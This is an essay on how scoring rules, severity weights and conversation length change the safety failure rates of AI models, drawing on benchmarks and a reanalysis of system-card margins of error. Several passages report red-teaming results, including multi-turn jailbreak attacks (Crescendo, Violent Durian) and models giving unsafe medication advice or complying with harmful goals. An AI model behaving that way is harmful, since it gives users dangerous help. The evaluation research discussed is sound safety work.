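The simplest scale is pass or fail. A three-level scale adds a borderline grade for answers on which reasonable graders might disagree. The homework assistant might get a borderline grade for writing one sentence of the pupil's essay and a failing grade for writing a paragraph. Evaluators still have to decide whether a borderline conversation counts as a failure.

Numerical scales make finer distinctions. Microsoft's *Risk and safety evaluators* grade content from 0 to 7, with a written definition for every two points. For violence, a fictional scene without graphic detail is low (2 or 3), and content that promotes terrorism is high (6 or 7). OpenAI's four-level scale in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) combines how bad the worst outcome could be with how likely it is. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a tool for automated behavioral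 tests, scores whole conversations from 1 to 10 for how strongly the model showed an unwanted behavior.

Many evaluators then use a severity threshold to turn the grades back into pass or fail. Gupta and colleagues count conversations that score 7 or more as failures. Microsoft by default passes everything up to 3, which includes all low-severity content. The choice of threshold has a large effect on the failure rate. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* uses a simplified version of Microsoft's scale and reports 95 low-severity, 39 medium-severity and 7 high-severity responses among 1,250. The failure rate is 11.3% if every grade above safe counts as a failure, 3.7% under Microsoft's default and 0.6% if only high severity counts.

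A different threshold doesn't necessarily change the order of the models. *SaFeR-Steer* tried looser and stricter pass marks, and its ranking stayed stable. The order is likely to change when the model that fails more often has less serious failures.

### Combining the grades of several turns

If graders score each reply separately, evaluators need a rule for combining those scores into one grade for the conversation. Suppose a score of 0 means acceptable and 3 means severe, and two conversations have six replies each.

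| Grades of the six replies | Worst turn | Average | Final turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Of the two conversations, the one with a single severe lapse is worse when each is graded by its worst turn, but better when graded by its average or final turn.

Worst-turn scoring gives a conversation the grade of its worst reply, which extends the pass/fail rule that one bad reply fails the whole conversation. *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday conversations with images, specifies that a later correction doesn't erase earlier unsafe guidance. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit for scoring conversations, uses the lowest turn score by default. The drawback is that a conversation with one lapse gets the same score as a conversation with five lapses of equal severity.

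Average turn scores reflect repeated lapses, and *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found that they closely tracked whole-conversation scores in mental-health chats. But a grader who reads the entire transcript can recognize harm that arises only when several harmless-looking answers are combined, which the paper's turn-level grader could not do because it scored each exchange without the earlier context.

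Final-turn scoring measures how the conversation ended. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of crisis support, uses this method and also tried a more lenient rule that gave credit for anything the model did right at any turn. The lenient rule marked another 13.5% of the rubric's criteria as met and agreed less with clinicians' grades. But the clinicians had instructions to grade the final turn, so this result can't show that the final turn is the right one to grade.

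### A worked reversal

Suppose a developer runs 200 independent conversations with an old version, A, and 200 with a new version, B, and grades each conversation by its worst turn.

| Version | Acceptable | Borderline | Moderate | Severe | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 (10%) |
| B | 170 | 24 | 5 | 1 | 30 (15%) |

B is worse if every failure counts equally. It is better if only severe failures count (0.5% against 2%) or if moderate and severe failures both count (3% against 5%).

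The developer could count all the failures but weight them by severity. With weights of 1, 3 and 10 for borderline, moderate and severe, A scores 10 × 1 + 6 × 3 + 4 × 10 = 68 and B scores 24 × 1 + 5 × 3 + 1 × 10 = 49. Lower is better, so B wins. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, A scores 34 and B scores 37, so A wins.

Adding or averaging severity grades numbered 1, 2 and 3 assumes that each step on the scale is equally large, as *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper on how much evaluation data to collect, explains. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that leaderboards routinely make this assumption, that it can reverse the direction of an estimated effect, and that more data won't correct the error.

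The developer can calculate which weights would reverse the verdict rather than defend one set. Compared with A, B has 14 more borderline failures, one fewer moderate failure and three fewer severe ones. If a moderate failure counts as two borderline ones, B scores better whenever a severe failure counts as more than four borderline ones. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) use the same approach for surveys in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* In American data, average happiness fell slightly as incomes rose. That result reverses if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times as large as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy." Readers can then judge whether such a scale is plausible. For safety failures, a ratio of four to one seems modest if "severe" means usable instructions for an attack and "borderline"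 means an overview with slightly too much detail.

Even so, the data don't establish whether A or B is safer. The difference in all failures has a p-value of about 0.13, and the difference in severe failures (four for A, one for B) has a p-value of about 0.37. With weights of 1, 3 and 10, B leads by 19 points, with a margin of error of 48. The five severe conversations account for almost four fifths of the variance in that comparison. If two of A's four severe conversations had gone well, A would have scored 48 and finished one point ahead of B.

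Heavier weights on severe failures therefore make the comparison depend more on the failures with the least data. Even with 1,250 responses, the seven high-severity ones in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* give a rate of 0.56% with a Wilson interval of 0.27% to 1.15%. To detect a drop in severe failures from 2% to 1% with 80% power, a developer would need about 2,300 independent conversations per version, compared with 683 for a rise in all failures from 10% to 15%.

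### When the weights don't matter

Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the weights of borderline, moderate and severe failures. The weighted total can be rewritten in terms of the three possible thresholds:

total = w₁ × (all failures) + (w₂ − w₁) × (moderate or severe) + (w₃ − w₂) × (severe).

For A with weights of 1, 3 and 10, this gives 1 × 20 + 2 × 10 + 7 × 4 = 68, as before. All three multipliers are positive if the weights are positive and increase with severity, so a version with fewer failures at every threshold has the lower total under any such weights. Statisticians say that the cumulative distributions don't cross in this case. In the example they do cross, because A has fewer failures overall and B has fewer at the two higher thresholds. If B had produced 24 borderline, 8 moderate and 4 severe failures, it would have matched A on severe failures and been worse at the other two thresholds, so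 no positive, increasing weights could have put it ahead.

A ranking that holds for all weights may still be due to chance. Kimeldorf, Sampson and Whitaker (1992), in *Min and Max Scorings for Two-Sample Ordinal Data*, calculate the smallest and largest values a test statistic can take under any increasing scores. One of their examples compares how courts in a New Mexico county dealt with 152 boys and 156 girls, on four levels from counseling to referral to juvenile court. The t statistic lies between −5.85 and −4.22, so the difference is significant for any increasing scores.

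Version B looks worst compared with version A under plain pass-or-fail scoring, with a p-value of about 0.13. Version A looks worst compared with B when the scoring ignores borderline failures and counts a moderate failure as about a sixth of a severe one, with a p-value of about 0.17. The developer can therefore reverse the ranking by changing the weights, but no weights that increase with severity produce a significant difference in either direction from these 400 conversations.

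Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial combines deaths with less serious events. They have taken weights from expert panels, patients' choices and estimates of healthy years lost. But Nguyen Duc and Wolbers (2016) note in *Weighted analysis of composite endpoints with simultaneous inference for flexible weight constraints* that a single set of weights acceptable to everyone is often hard to find. People can more easily agree on an order, for example that a severe failure is at least as bad as a moderate one. Nguyen Duc and Wolbers propose a method that gives confidence intervals that remain valid across all weights consistent with the agreed order. Readers can then apply their own weights without increasing the risk of a false finding, but the intervals are wider than those from a single set of weights fixed in advance.

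### Rank tests and ordinal regression

Some statistical methods use only the order of the grades and do not need weights. One of these, the Mann–Whitney test, compares every conversation from one version with every conversation from the other. In the example, B's conversation is worse in 13.7% of these pairs, A's is worse in 9.2%, and the rest are ties. A therefore ranks as safer, with a p-value of about 0.17.

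The test still weights the grades. Kimeldorf and colleagues explain that it is essentially equivalent to scoring each grade by its average rank. Here, that makes a severe failure only 1.16 times as bad as a borderline one, because few conversations fall between them in the ranking. These weights reflect how common each grade is, not how harmful it is. *Ordinal data, metadata, and models* (2021) objects to rank tests for this reason. Any method that orders two sets of results has to weigh many small harms against a few large ones, and a rank test gives common outcomes more influence than rare ones without anyone choosing this.

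The most common form of ordinal regression, the proportional odds model, assumes that a change of version multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor at every severity threshold. The odds are the number of failures divided by the number of other conversations. B's odds are 1.59 times A's for all failures, 0.59 times for moderate or severe failures and 0.25 times for severe ones. The model combines these ratios into a common odds ratio of about 1.5, which suggests that B is worse at every severity threshold.

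In *Role of the Proportional Odds Assumption for the Analysis of Ordinal Outcomes*, Long, Wiegers and colleagues (2025) show that the proportional odds model still gives a valid test of whether there is any difference, since two identical versions would have equal odds at every threshold. But they argue that no single number can accurately describe effects that go in opposite directions. In a trial of skull surgery for brain injury, the common odds ratio indicated a significant net benefit, but patients who had the surgery were less likely to make a good recovery, and there were signs that more of them survived in a vegetative state or with severe disability. Long and colleagues recommend always reporting how many patients fell into each category.

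Ordinal methods are most useful when a change moves results in the same direction throughout the scale. *Statistical reanalysis of vascular event outcomes* found that analyses of severity-ordered outcomes in trials to prevent strokes and heart attacks were more efficient than simple counts of events. A developer could expect a similar gain if a new version were slightly worse at every severity threshold, but not if it had fewer severe failures and more borderline ones.

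### Fixing the rules before seeing the results

A developer who has already seen the results for A and B can justify either release decision by choosing the weights. Choosing the statistical test after seeing the results causes a similar problem. Long and colleagues simulated trials with no real effect and chose the test based on a preliminary check of the proportional odds assumption. This raised the false alarm rate from 5% to 8%.

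Rules for scoring unusual outputs can also change a ranking. *IatroBench* (2026) grades medical answers for the harm done by withholding help. GPT-5.2's 125 scores include 18 empty outputs, each with a harm score of 4, and its average of 1.13 is the second worst of six models. The study's preregistered analysis plan excluded empty outputs. Without them, the average would be about 0.65, the best of the six. Either rule is defensible, since an empty answer leaves a patient without help but may come from a technical fault. Setting the rule in advance keeps evaluators from choosing one because it favors a particular model.

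The plan for a safety test therefore needs to define each grade and set the rule for combining turns, the severity threshold and any weights before the test begins. Publishing the number of conversations in each grade lets readers try other weights.

### The case for pass or fail

Pass-or-fail results are easier to repeat because graders have to apply only one cutoff instead of several. Gupta and colleagues found that their model grader and human graders agreed most consistently at the two ends of the scale and less consistently in the middle, where the extra grades lie.

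Minor failures are also common enough to measure. If a model's limits loosen gradually, the change may appear in dozens of borderline conversations before it causes one severe failure, and a score dominated by severe failures would barely change. Minor harms can also add up. *Importance of Low- and Moderate-Grade Adverse Events in Patients' Treatment Experience* found that patients in a cancer trial who had more low- and moderate-grade side effects were more likely to stop treatment soon afterward because of them. Many trials record such side effects poorly because researchers assume they matter little.

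The most serious objection to severity grading is that a developer with a disappointing result can reread the failures and find a reason to call each one borderline, especially if a release depends on it. Each decision may sound reasonable even if together they hide a regression. Under a pass-or-fail rubric, the developer would have to argue that an unacceptable answer was acceptable. Graders who don't know which version produced a transcript can't favor the new one, but they can still be too lenient toward both.

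### The case for grading

Some answers harm users far more than others. When a total counts all failures alike, the most frequent kind determines the result. *Making Sense of Composite Endpoints in Clinical Research* describes a trial in which blood clots below the knee, with 129 cases, largely accounted for the difference between two treatments. The review warns that such totals mislead when the important outcomes are the rarer ones. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), which graded the severity of factual errors made by 21 language models, found that models with the same accuracy could differ tenfold in their rate of catastrophic errors.

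Severity grading can also measure the harm of not helping. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical advice, individual models made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, while doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37%. A pass-or-fail rubric can count a refusal as a failure, but it can't distinguish an unhelpful refusal from a dangerous one.

Much of the disagreement is about whether minor failures predict severe ones. If versions that fail more often also fail more severely, the overall failure rate is a good measure of both and is based on more data. But some training methods may change the proportion of failures that are severe. OpenAI's safe-completion training teaches a model to give the most helpful answer that is still safe, instead of choosing between full help and refusal. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, the models trained this way produced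 less severe content when they failed. A new version trained like this could plausibly have B's pattern of more borderline failures and fewer severe ones, and its pass-or-fail results would then show a regression even though serious harm had decreased.

A developer can test this by continuing B's 24 borderline conversations with a more insistent simulated user. If many become severe, the borderline grades were early warnings. If B's responses get no worse, its higher failure rate matters less.

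## What controlled experiments show about conversation length and scoring rules

In the invented example, whether version A or B was safer depended on which failures counted. Several research teams have measured such effects on real models by giving many models the same scenarios and varying the conversation length or the scoring rule.

### Several failure rates from the same conversations

Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, tested eight models on 500 scripted conversations about medicines. In the first message, a user describes a serious illness, says they plan to treat it without a doctor and asks for help with medication. Two more messages seek the same help in different ways, for example by asking what doctors usually prescribe. Every model received the same user messages, and two physicians reviewed all the scenarios.

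GPT-4o graded the 12,000 answers as safe, leaky or unsafe. An answer is unsafe if it recommends a medicine, gives a dose, suggests a substitute or helps the user obtain one, even if it includes a warning. A leaky answer reveals relevant information about medicines but does none of these things.

The share of unsafe answers rose from 26.4% at the first turn to 63.0% at the second, then fell to 53.1% at the third. Of the 4,000 conversations, 71.6% contained at least one unsafe answer. The same transcripts give very different failure rates under different rules:

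| Rule | All eight models | Grok 4.3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three answers unsafe | 20.5% | 3.4% | 13.0% | 16.6% | 24.2% |
| First answer unsafe | 26.4% | 14.8% | 20.0% | 20.4% | 25.8% |
| Average of the three answers | 47.5% | 17.5% | 35.5% | 47.4% | 67.8% |
| Last answer unsafe | 53.1% | 12.0% | 34.6% | 56.0% | 86.4% |
| At least one answer unsafe | 71.6% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 74.2% | 97.2% |

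Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 look equally safe on their first answers. They differ by 15 points if one unsafe answer fails the conversation, and by 21 points if only the last answer counts. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks sixth of the eight models on first answers and last under both of those rules.

Scoring only the last answer misses 742 of the 2,864 conversations with an unsafe answer, because the model gave the unsafe answer earlier and ended with a better one. This benefits some models much more than others. About two thirds of Grok 4.3's failed conversations ended without an unsafe answer, compared with 11% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Even so, the eight models rank in the same order whether a test scores only the last answer or counts an unsafe answer at any point.

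Jamil and Schmitt's main measure is the collapse rate, which is how often a model that first answered safely later gave an unsafe answer. This happened in 1,789 of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe answer (61.4%). The measure excludes conversations that began with an unsafe answer, so it can favor a model that fails early. Llama 4 Maverick has a lower collapse rate than DeepSeek v4 Pro (79.5% against 81.9%), although more of its conversations contain an unsafe answer (90.6% against 86.6%). Llama gave a safe first answer in only 219 conversations, so the collapse rate leaves out many of its failures.

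The second message asks a different question from the first, so length alone does not explain the jump in unsafe answers between them. Among conversations with a safe first answer, the second answer was unsafe in 21.5% of cases when the user asked what to get from a pharmacy and in 79.9% when the user mentioned a treatment that someone with similar symptoms had received. To separate the effects of wording and position, the researchers would have had to ask the same question at different points in the conversation.

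### Whether models weaken as conversations get longer

Longer conversations fail more often even when the risk per reply is constant, so it is useful to compare the measured rise in failure rate with the rise that constant risk would produce.

*CompanionSafe* tested ten models as companions in 1,300 scenarios and generated new dialogues at each of four lengths. On average, the models failed in 9.8% of dialogues with one turn (a user message and a reply), 19.7% with three, 25.1% with five and 28.1% with seven. If every reply carried an independent 9.8% risk of failure, about 51% of the seven-turn dialogues would have failed. The same calculation, using each model's own one-turn rate, also overestimates the increase for nine of the ten models.

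That comparison is imperfect because the opening replies also differed. Only 16% of the failed seven-turn dialogues first failed at the opening reply. That is about 4.6% of all seven-turn dialogues, less than half the one-turn rate. The simulated user may have started more gently when it had more messages to come, or the grader may have cited a later, clearer lapse.

The timing of failures within the seven-turn dialogues avoids this problem. Among dialogues that were still safe, the risk of failure was about 5% at the first reply, 6% at each of the next two, 5% at each of the two after that and 3% at each of the last two. These figures don't suggest that the models generally weakened, and the lower risk at the end doesn't show that they became more careful, since the dialogues that were still safe after five replies were probably the easier ones.

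Length still changed some comparisons between models. MiniMax-M3 failed less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash in one-turn dialogues (2.6% versus 3.5%) but more often in seven-turn dialogues (18.5% versus 8.1%). The improvements between five and seven turns for Gemini 3.8 Flash (0.1 points) and GLM 5.3 Flash (0.5 points) were well within the margin of error. The true margins are probably wider than 1,300 dialogues would suggest, because the scenarios test only 135 distinct behaviors.

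A constant risk per reply closely fits the results of Jindal and colleagues. In their 6,300 conversations, the share with at least one harmful reply was 5.7% when the limit was five turns, 6.7% at six and 7.9% at seven. A risk of about 1.2% per reply would give 5.7%, 6.8% and 7.9%. Jindal and colleagues say the increase may come from the extra opportunities for a harmful reply or from the subtler approach that a longer conversation allows.

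The study reports a significant difference between five and seven turns. However, all seven tested models received the same opening requests, so the conversations were not independent. A correlation of about 0.2 between conversations that share a request would be enough to make the difference nonsignificant. The models, which include Llama 2 and GPT-4o, are also now old.

Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMT*, presented the same 2,000 harmful requests, each with an image, as single prompts and at the end of longer dialogues. Averaged over 17 models, the failure rates were:

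| Single prompt | 2 turns | 4 turns | 6 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.0% | 33.2% | 43.7% | 44.7% | 49.1% |

Other language models wrote these dialogues in advance, including the assistant's side, so the tested model apparently gave only the final answer. If so, extra opportunities to fail can't explain the rise. But the researchers also edited refusals out of the dialogues, so longer dialogues contained more examples of an assistant cooperating. The dialogues also disguised the requests, and many requests entered the benchmark because three models had blocked them as single prompts, which probably lowers the starting rate. The largest increase, 14 points, occurs between the single prompt and the shortest dialogue, where disguise and selection matter most.

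The results in *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* don't follow the same pattern. The benchmark has 715 single prompts and 100 scripted four-turn conversations, and the grader scores each conversation as a whole. Four of the 13 models failed less often in conversations than on single prompts. GLM-4-32B, for example, failed on 35.5% of the prompts and in 13.0% of the conversations. Because the two tests contain different situations, the difference in failure rates doesn't measure the effect of adding turns.

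The two tests also rank different models first. The benchmark scores answers from −2 (clearly helps with something dangerous) to +2 (safe and helpful), and negative scores count as failures. On single prompts, InternLM2.5-20B averaged 1.14 and GLM-4-32B averaged 0.46. In conversations, InternLM2.5-20B averaged 0.65 and GLM-4-32B averaged 1.31. The 95% bootstrap intervals for the two models don't overlap in either test, so this reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. Many of the smaller changes in rank could be, because with only 100 conversations the intervals are two to three times as wide as those for single prompts.

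### Whether partial compliance counts as failure

Graded scoring became influential in research on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. In 2024, Souly and colleagues published StrongREJECT, a benchmark that scores how specific and convincing a harmful answer is. They found that existing automated graders greatly overstated the success of jailbreaks compared with human judgment. Jailbreaks that got past this training also tended to make the model less capable, so a model could comply and still give a malicious user little of use.

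*MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites this work to support grading answers by the harmful capability they provide instead of by their tone. It uses five categories: full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and no usable response. Step-by-step harmful instructions surrounded by disclaimers count as full compliance, and a discussion of ethics without usable content counts as an indirect refusal. The strict failure rate counts only full compliance as a failure, while the lenient rate also counts partial compliance.

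Counting partial compliance as a success makes little difference for direct requests in a single message. Averaged over six models, the success rate was 3.1% under the strict rule, which counts only full compliance, and 4.4% under the lenient rule, which also counts partial compliance. The choice of rule matters much more when an automated attacker has up to ten turns to pursue each of 200 harmful goals. The worst grade in a run was full compliance in 28.5% of runs with the Crescendo procedure and 27.5% with Violent Durian, so the two look about equally effective under the strict rule. It was partial compliance in another 44.1% of Crescendo runs and 8.7% of Violent Durian runs, so under the lenient rule Crescendo succeeds about twice as often (72.6% compared with 36.2%).

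The table gives the failure rates of the six models, in percent:

| Model | Crescendo, strict | Crescendo, lenient | Violent Durian, strict | Violent Durian, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 20 | 67 | 72 | 80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27 | 83 | 9 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 28 | 73 | 27 | 42 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 34 | 79 | 25 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 84 | 31 | 45 |

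Against Crescendo, Gemini 3 Flash falls from third safest to fifth under the lenient rule, which counts partial compliance. It is level with GPT-4o under the strict rule but ten points worse under the lenient one. With about 200 runs per model, that gap would be significant as a single comparison, but it is not after correcting for all fifteen pairs of models. Against Violent Durian, both rules rank the models in the same order. The choice of attack affects the ranking more than the choice of rule, since Qwen2.5-Omni is the second safest model against Crescendo and by far the least safe against Violent Durian.

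The strict rate also depends on separating full compliance from everything else, which people find hard. When two annotators sorted 50 responses this way, their agreement was 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues use the lenient rate as their main measure because it doesn't change when a response moves from full to partial compliance.

In the medication conversations, counting leaky answers as failures raises the overall failure rate from 71.6% to 78.7% and doesn't change the order of the eight models. But it adds 13 points to GPT-5.4's rate and only 6 to DeepSeek v4 Pro's, so the gap between them shrinks from 12 points to 5. In the Chinese benchmark, the average score and the plain failure rate also give the same order, apart from one tie. Those models' failure rates range from 13% to 93%, and changing the scoring rule can't easily reverse differences that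 large. Two versions of the same model are usually much closer together, so we can't infer much about small regressions from these stable rankings.

Combining several measures into one index can rank a model above another that fails less often. SafeMT's Safety Index gives short conversations far more weight than long ones and penalizes a model whose verdicts on the same request vary with length. GPT-4o scores better than Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.622 against 0.605), even though it fails more often at every dialogue length, including 46.8% against 33.9% at four turns. The two models' weighted failure rates are almost equal, so the penalty for inconsistency determines their order.

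This penalty starts at the first conversation length at which a request succeeds. A model that fails at two, four, six and eight turns receives no penalty, but one that fails at two turns and resists at the other three lengths is penalized. The index can therefore favor a model that fails consistently.

Jindal and colleagues use a more transparent index, which multiplies the share of conversations without a harmful reply by the share without a refusal. The Llama 2 models had the lowest failure rates of the seven models tested, but they refused so often that they scored lowest on this index, at 44% and 49%. GPT-4o scored highest, at 78%. Whether ranking by failure rate or by the index is more useful depends on the product, and Jindal and colleagues note that frequent refusals may be desirable where child safety is at stake.

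### How far the rates depend on the test conditions

If researchers hold the scenarios, simulated user, model settings and grader constant, they can attribute a difference between two scores to the models or to the scoring rule, within sampling error. They can study length in the same way if nothing else changes with it. Absolute rates are less informative because they depend heavily on the test conditions.

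*CompanionSafe* compared four language models as the simulated user, each with 130 scenarios and the same three tested models. The overall failure rate ranged from 5.1% to 18.7% depending on the simulated user. For GPT-4o mini alone, it ranged from 11.5% to 46.1%. The main experiment used the simulated user that provoked the most failures, which helps find weaknesses but raises the failure rates. In *MUSE*, replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 as the attacker raised Crescendo's average strict rate from 25% to 69% on 50 goals.

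None of these experiments estimates how often models fail in ordinary use. That would require knowing how often real users bring up each situation and how they respond to the model's answers. Every user in the medication test declares an intention to self-treat a serious condition, and Jamil and Schmitt state that their rates don't measure real-world prevalence. *MUSE* starts from 200 goals, all harmful. If only one conversation in a thousand resembled those in a test, a 70% failure rate in the test would contribute 0.07 percentage points to the overall rate, and the models' behavior in the other 999 conversations would remain unknown.

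Results from a scripted test can still differ between runs with different model settings. Jamil and Schmitt ran their medication conversations once with less uniform settings and again with harmonized ones. GPT-5.4's share of conversations with an unsafe answer fell from 89.6% to 74.2%, and Grok 4.3's fell from 50.0% to 35.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose slightly from 47.2% to 49.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in the first run, and Grok 4.3 had the lowest in the second. Shifts of 14 or 15 points are larger than most regressions a developer would look for, so it is hard to compare a new version's score with an old version's score from a run with different settings.

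## What developers' release reports show about small regressions

For each new system card, Anthropic retests earlier models on the same version of each test as the new model, which reduces the problem of changed settings. For several categories, it also publishes margins of error with the scores. Outsiders can use these figures to check some of Anthropic's statements about whether a model has become worse.

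### What the "±" means

In the safety sections of the cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5.1, most scores come with a "±" that Anthropic doesn't define. Its meaning can be inferred from one test in the Fable 5.1 card, because Anthropic gives the test's size. Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 99.67% (± 0.66%) of 300 harmful single prompts about elections, which is 299 of 300. The 95% margin of error for that result is 0.65 points, or 0.66 with a standard correction for small samples. The standard error is only half as large. So the "±" is almost certainly a 95% margin, calculated as if the prompts were independent.

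Anthropic doesn't state the number of conversations in most of its multi-turn tests, but it can be roughly estimated from the margins of error. A self-harm score of 60% ± 14% fits 50 conversations. All seven self-harm scores in the Opus 4.8 card are even numbers, as they would be if each of 50 conversations counted for two percentage points. The margins fit about 160 conversations per model for the child safety tests and about 120 for the multi-turn election test. For Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, most margins imply roughly twice as many conversations. Anthropic combines these two models' results with and without "thinking," in which the model reasons before it answers.

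If these estimates are right, the published margins do not account for clustering. How much wider the margins should be depends on the number of scenarios, which Anthropic gives for influence operations (sixteen) but not for child safety or self-harm. If the child safety conversations also came from sixteen scenarios, and the correlation were 0.3 as in earlier examples, the margin on a score of 84% would be about 11 percentage points instead of 6.

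The table shows the appropriate response rates of nine models without a system prompt.

| Model | System card | Child safety | Suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | 95% ± 3 | 70% ± 13 |
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | 88% ± 5 | 54% ± 14 |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | 83% ± 6 | 44% ± 14 |
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | 91% ± 4 | 58% ± 14 |
| Mythos 5 | Fable 5.1 | 89% ± 5 | 54% ± 14 |
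| Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | 88% ± 5 | 58% ± 14 |
| Sonnet 5 | Fable 5.1 | 88% ± 3 | 63% ± 10 |
| Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 | 86% ± 4 | 69% ± 9 |
| Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.1 | 84% ± 6 | 60% ± 14 |

Scores from different cards are harder to compare than scores from the same card. For the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.6 as both the simulated user and the grader. The new simulated user pushed more persuasively, the new grader was slightly stricter, and Anthropic adjusted a few rubrics to suit the new grader. A model could score lower than in an earlier card without having changed. Anthropic kept Opus 4.6 as the simulated user for the Fable 5.1 card, but Anthropic also mentions "routine evaluation updates" that changed earlier models' scores. No model appears in both halves of the table, so readers can't measure the effect of those updates.

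### The five-point drop in child safety

Mythos 5 behaved appropriately in 89% (± 5%) of the child safety conversations, and its successor, Fable 5.1, did so in 84% (± 6%). Anthropic describes Fable 5.1's results as within the margin of error of those for other recent models.

The margin of error for the difference is the square root of 5² + 6², or 7.8 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of almost 13 points to a rise of almost 3. The observed change is not statistically significant (p is about 0.2). But if all rates seemed equally likely before the test, the probability that Fable 5.1 is worse is about 90%. Fable 5.1 would pass a non-inferiority test only if Anthropic accepted a fall of 13 points, which would more than double the failure rate, from 11% to 24%.

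A test of this size would detect a drop like the one in the earlier example, from 90% to 85%, only about a quarter of the time. To reach the usual 80% power, Anthropic would need about 730 independent conversations per version.

The same number of conversations gives a much more precise comparison when the models run with claude.ai's system prompt, because scores near 100% vary less between runs. With that prompt, Fable 5 scored 98% and Fable 5.1 scored 100%. Assuming about 160 independent conversations each, these results rule out a fall of more than about one point, so Fable 5.1 would pass a non-inferiority test even with a three-point margin. The uncertainty about child safety therefore mainly concerns developers who build on the model without a comparable system prompt.

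### Two uses of "margin of error"

Two scores can be "within the margin of error" of each other because their intervals overlap or because the interval for their difference includes zero. These two tests can give different results, as they do in the Opus 4.8 card. Opus 4.8 scored 91% (± 4%) on child safety and Opus 4.7 scored 83% (± 6%), which Anthropic calls an improvement, "though within the margin of error." The intervals overlap between 87% and 89%, but the interval for the difference, 8 ± 7.2 points, excludes zero, so the improvement is statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.03.

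A few pages later, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8's self-harm score was 78% (± 12%) with the claude.ai system prompt and 58% (± 14%) without it. These intervals also overlap, and the p-value is again about 0.03. Anthropic calls this difference a "significant quantitative improvement." It may mean "large" by "significant," but it still describes two results of almost equal statistical strength in opposite ways.

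Neither result is strong. Both calculations assume independent conversations, and either difference could lose its significance after a correction for clustering or for the many comparisons in the card. Anthropic understated an improvement in the child safety example, and it would be dismissing an eight-point decline if it described one in the same words.

### Whether child safety scores are falling

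Anthropic released Mythos 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 in that order, and their child safety scores were 89%, 88%, 86% and 84%. Four equally safe models would score in descending order by chance one time in 24. If a developer tracked twelve unrelated categories, the chance of seeing such a sequence in at least one of them would be 40%.

A straight line fitted to the scores, with more weight on the more precise ones, falls by about 1.7 points per release, plus or minus 2.3 points, so either a steady decline or no decline is plausible. The trend also depends on which model it starts from. Opus 4.7, which is older than all four models, scored 83%.

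These four models are also not successive versions of one product. Anthropic develops several lines of models that differ in capability, and a Sonnet model that scores below a Mythos model hasn't regressed from it. It makes more sense to compare each model with its predecessor in the same line:

| Line | Earlier model | Later model | Change and margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Opus 4.8: 91% | Opus 5: 86% | −5 ± 5.7 |
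| Sonnet | Sonnet 4.6: 95% | Sonnet 5: 88% | −7 ± 4.2 |
| Mythos and Fable | Mythos 5: 89% | Fable 5.1: 84% | −5 ± 7.8 |

Scores fell in all three lines. Weighted toward the more precise comparisons, the average change is −6.1 points with a margin of 3.1, which is stronger evidence of a decline than any single comparison. But the Opus and Sonnet comparisons use scores from two different cards. If Anthropic's updates made the test harder, both lines could have scored lower without becoming less safe. Mythos 5 is weak evidence against this explanation. It scored one point higher than Mythos Preview across the same two cards, but it may have improved by enough to offset a harder test.

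Anthropic could settle the question by running Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 through the current test. If they still scored 91% and 95%, that would show the decline is real, whereas scores in the high 80s would show the test has become harder.

Anthropic described all three newer models in similar terms. In the Opus 5 card, it called the model's multi-turn behavior "in line with Opus 4.8," and it judged Sonnet 5's overall safety performance comparable to that of Sonnet 4.6. These statements cover many categories, so they may well be right overall even if a model is worse than its predecessor on child safety.

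### Suicide and self-harm

On suicide and self-harm, the score instead rose from 54% for Mythos 5 to 60% for Fable 5.1. Each score has a margin of error of 14 points, so the difference has a margin of about 20, and the true change could be anywhere from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 26. If there were 50 conversations per model, Mythos 5 behaved appropriately in 27 and Fable 5.1 in 30, a difference of three conversations.

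Anthropic calls the two models' overall performance in this domain comparable. The results are consistent with that, but also with a serious regression. With 50 independent conversations per version and a starting rate of 60%, the true rate would have to fall to about 33% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Even the 14-point rise from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 was not statistically significant.

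Opus 5 scored 11 points higher than Opus 4.8, but Sonnet 5 scored 7 points lower than Sonnet 4.6. Neither difference is significant.

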